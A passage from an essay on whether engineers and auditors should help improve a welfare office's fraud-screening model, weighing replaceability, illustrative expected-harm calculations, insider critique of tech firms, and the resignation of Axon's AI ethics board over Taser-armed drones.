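The defence can succeed if the replacement would do something worse. The office could also close its gap by lowering group B's cut-off, which would raise the number of false accusations to 1,600. An engineer who takes the job to prevent that has a reason Gardner would accept, while one who takes it for the salary can't claim that reason afterwards. Motive can matter here, even though the claimants are equally well off either way, if the engineer's justification is a separate question from whether the claimants are lucky that this engineer took the job.

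Being replaceable also reduces the good that the engineer can do. If there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody else would do identical work, accepting the job has only a tenth of the expected effect, good or bad, that it would have if nobody else would do it. Christiano's argument that companies would have developed RLHF anyway likewise implies that its developers did less good as well as less harm. An auditor with a reputation as a critic may be harder to replace, because a certificate from an unknown firm would persuade fewer people.

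### What claimants gain and what they risk

If the engineer refuses, the people the office is about to accuse lose the most. The office currently makes 1,200 false accusations, and the engineer could reduce this to 800. But a programme with a fairer, certified model is easier to expand. To use invented odds, the programme might have a 20 per cent chance of tripling in size if nobody does the work, and a 50 per cent chance if the engineer fixes the model and the auditor certifies it.

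| | False accusations at the current size | Chance of tripling | Expected false accusations | Expected honest claimants screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the work | 1,200 | 20% | 1,680 | 28,000 |
| With the work | 800 | 50% | 1,600 | 40,000 |

Without the work, the expected number of false accusations is 0.8 × 1,200 + 0.2 × 3,600 = 1,680. With it, the number is 0.5 × 800 + 0.5 × 2,400 = 1,600. On this measure, the work does slightly more good than harm, but it would break even if it raised the chance of expansion to 55 per cent instead of 50. If the programme already had at least an even chance of tripling, the work couldn't increase the expected number of false accusations. People therefore have more reason to improve a system if they expect it to spread anyway.

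The result is very different if being screened is itself the harm, as Amsterdam's Participation Council believed. The expected number of honest people screened rises from 28,000 to 40,000, and any increase in the chance of expansion makes the result worse. Most people would probably count both harms and consider a false accusation much more serious. But the work prevents only 80 expected false accusations while adding 12,000 expected screenings, so it does more harm than good if being screened is more than 1/150 as bad as a false accusation.

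Expected false accusations fall from 1,120 to 800 in group A but rise from 560 to 800 in group B, because the programme becomes more likely to grow while the model's error rate for group B stays the same. The engineer would be helping people in group A by putting people in group B at greater risk without giving them a say.

The engineer and the auditor also affect these numbers differently. If the engineer fixed the model without publicity, and the chance of expansion stayed at 20 per cent, the expected number of false accusations would fall from 1,680 to 1,120. If the auditor's certificate then raised the chance to 50 per cent, the number would rise again to 1,600. On those assumptions, the certificate creates all the risk and adds almost none of the benefit. An engineer who knows that the office wants the fix to get the certificate can't ignore the certificate's effect, but might be able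 to fix the model without helping to certify it.

These figures leave out the possibility that the office abandons the model, as Amsterdam did. If leaving the gap unfixed creates even a 7 per cent chance of that, refusing to help leads to fewer expected false accusations by the model than helping does. Caseworkers would still make mistakes without the model, so the true break-even point is higher.

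Nobody knows the odds for a programme like this, and small changes in them reverse the answer. The engineer can still ask whether the office has a budget for expansion and whether the expansion depends on a fairness test. People who put a sure benefit ahead of a speculative risk may also reasonably give more weight to the 400 claimants whom the work would protect immediately, but this doesn't help someone who thinks the screening itself is the main wrong.

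### Changing the goal from inside

An engineer or auditor might also agree to help in the hope of changing what the system is for. *The AI Ethicist's Dirty Hands Problem* (Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher, 2023) describes a dilemma for critics of large technology companies, who may need those companies' power to change anything. Insiders can talk directly to decision-makers, but their presence makes the company look open to criticism, and they tend to end up working on minor technical problems. Outsiders keep their credibility but may be ignored. Sætra and colleagues recommend combining inside and outside work, along with stronger government regulation.

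That is good advice for a whole field, but they also propose an exercise that is more useful to one person choosing where to work. The person imagines challenging the company, first privately and then in public, and predicts whether it would respond with resistance, inaction or sanctions. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, and later founded an independent research institute.

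Pressure on insiders can be much less obvious than that. In a chapter of *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022), Corinne Cath and Os Keyes, who co-wrote the slurry satire, describe doing industry-funded research. As a doctoral student, Cath worked on projects for large social media companies. When she suggested criticizing their business model, senior researchers told her that the funding had no strings attached, but that they would not tell a company to give up its "golden goose". Cath concludes that companies influence research mainly by choosing researchers whose criticism they can live with.

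Keyes had a Microsoft fellowship that left them free to study what they liked, and they testified to Washington state's legislature in favour of regulating facial recognition. Microsoft argued against regulation, saying it could deal with the technology's biases itself with the help of experts from marginalized communities, which Keyes writes meant "people like me". The two accounts condense many experiences, so they illustrate how funding can work but not how often it works that way.

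Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* that technology companies take ethics work more seriously when it looks quantitative, and that complaints based on personal experience struggle to gain the same standing. Widder interviewed 75 technologists, some of whom had raised ethical concerns with their employers and seen nothing happen. The interviewees weren't a random sample, but if Widder is right, an engineer who earns a manager's trust by reducing error gaps can't assume that the manager will listen to doubts about the objective.

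In the 1960s, the philosopher André Gorz suggested a way to choose among reforms. A reformist reform is limited to what the existing system can accommodate. A non-reformist reform starts from what people need, and changes who has power so that larger changes become possible later. Green has applied this distinction to data science, arguing that data scientists tend towards reformist reforms because they start from an institution's own definition of the problem. They should judge a project both by whether it improves the current system and by whether it leads towards the larger change they want.

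For the welfare office, equalizing error rates is a reformist reform, because the office can do it without giving anything up. Giving claimants the right to see and contest their scores, or the power to veto an expansion of the system, would be closer to what Gorz called a non-reformist reform. So would de Zwart's idea of looking for people who are missing out on benefits.

It can be hard to tell in advance whether a reform will strengthen a harmful system or weaken it. The Steikers argue that the Supreme Court's death penalty rules strengthened the punishment for two decades before they helped make death sentences rare. An engineer can at least ask whether a reform gives people outside the organization something they could use to challenge the system.

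### Axon's ethics board

Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board whose twelve members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The board could only advise, but it influenced several decisions, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Axon kept facial recognition off its products, withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, and supported laws to control licence-plate readers.

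In spring 2022 the board considered a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would use only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. It voted 8–4 against the trial. Because Axon was free to ignore the vote, the board also set out the controls a responsible trial would need and began writing a public report. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to place in schools and other public buildings, with live camera surveillance to help activate them. The board had never considered this use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, had begged Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce it without consulting the board.

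Nine members resigned four days later, saying they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Only eight had voted against the smaller trial, so at least one person who had been willing to let it go ahead also resigned. The disagreement was therefore partly about whether the company would keep its promise to consult the board.

Axon paused the project but did not give up its goal. The resignations probably contributed to the pause, although the announcement had also drawn wide criticism. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that by April 2023 the company was again describing armed robots as a long-term opportunity, and that in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. It had not yet shipped any Taser drones. Axon argued that such weapons could replace police gunfire and save lives, so people disagreed about whether the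 goal was bad.

Leaving also had a downside, because the board had been able to tell the public what Axon was planning. An Axon executive ran the council that replaced it, and the council published no reports on its website. The Markup also found that the old board's reports seemed to have disappeared from the site.

The board's best-known success was also temporary. In December 2025, six years after Axon agreed not to put facial recognition on body cameras, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing cameras that had it. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025), Axon's chief executive explains that the company had paused because of concerns about bias, accuracy and oversight, and had told the industry "not yet". A company can answer concerns about accuracy by making the technology more accurate. That would not so easily answer Friedman,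 who told the Associated Press that month, in a report carried by the *Daily Herald*, that nobody should use such technologies without a clear indication of their benefits.

### Between joining and refusing

The board's members did more than choose between helping and leaving, and the engineer and the auditor have several options too:

- Publish the objection with the result.
- Make the help conditional on a review of the system's purpose.
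- Limit how the client may use their names.
- Resign in public if the client breaks its promises.

An auditor can put the objection in the same document as the error rates. The auditor might write in the summary that the model wrongly flags 4 per cent of honest claimants in each group, which means 800 false accusations, and that the audit did not assess whether the office should screen everyone. If that wording reduced the chance of expansion from 50 to 30 per cent, the expected number of false accusations would fall from 1,600 to 1,280. The client may refuse to publish such a summary, so the auditor needs to get the right to publish it before starting work.

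Conditions also work better early on, while the office still needs help. A promise to "consider the purpose" is too vague to enforce. A useful condition would specify who will review the purpose and by what date, and would bar the programme from expanding until the review is finished. Axon had agreed to consult its board, but the board could not delay an announcement, and the company went ahead without the board.

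Limiting the use of a name matters most when the client is paying for the name. An engineer could agree to fix the model on condition that the office doesn't use their name in press releases or budget requests. If the certificate creates most of the risk, as in the calculation above, this keeps most of the benefit to claimants. The protection is incomplete, because the office might still advertise the lower error rates without naming anyone.

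A public resignation can withdraw the credibility a person has lent, but only once. It works best for well-known people who can explain their reasons without breaking a confidentiality agreement, and few junior engineers are in that position. Cath and Keyes point out that senior academics can survive a bad decision about funding much more easily than their students can. They suggest that people choose refusal together, as a tactic that may be temporary. If the whole engineering team declined to work on an expansion until someone had reviewed its purpose, the office would find them much harder to replace than one engineer who resigned.
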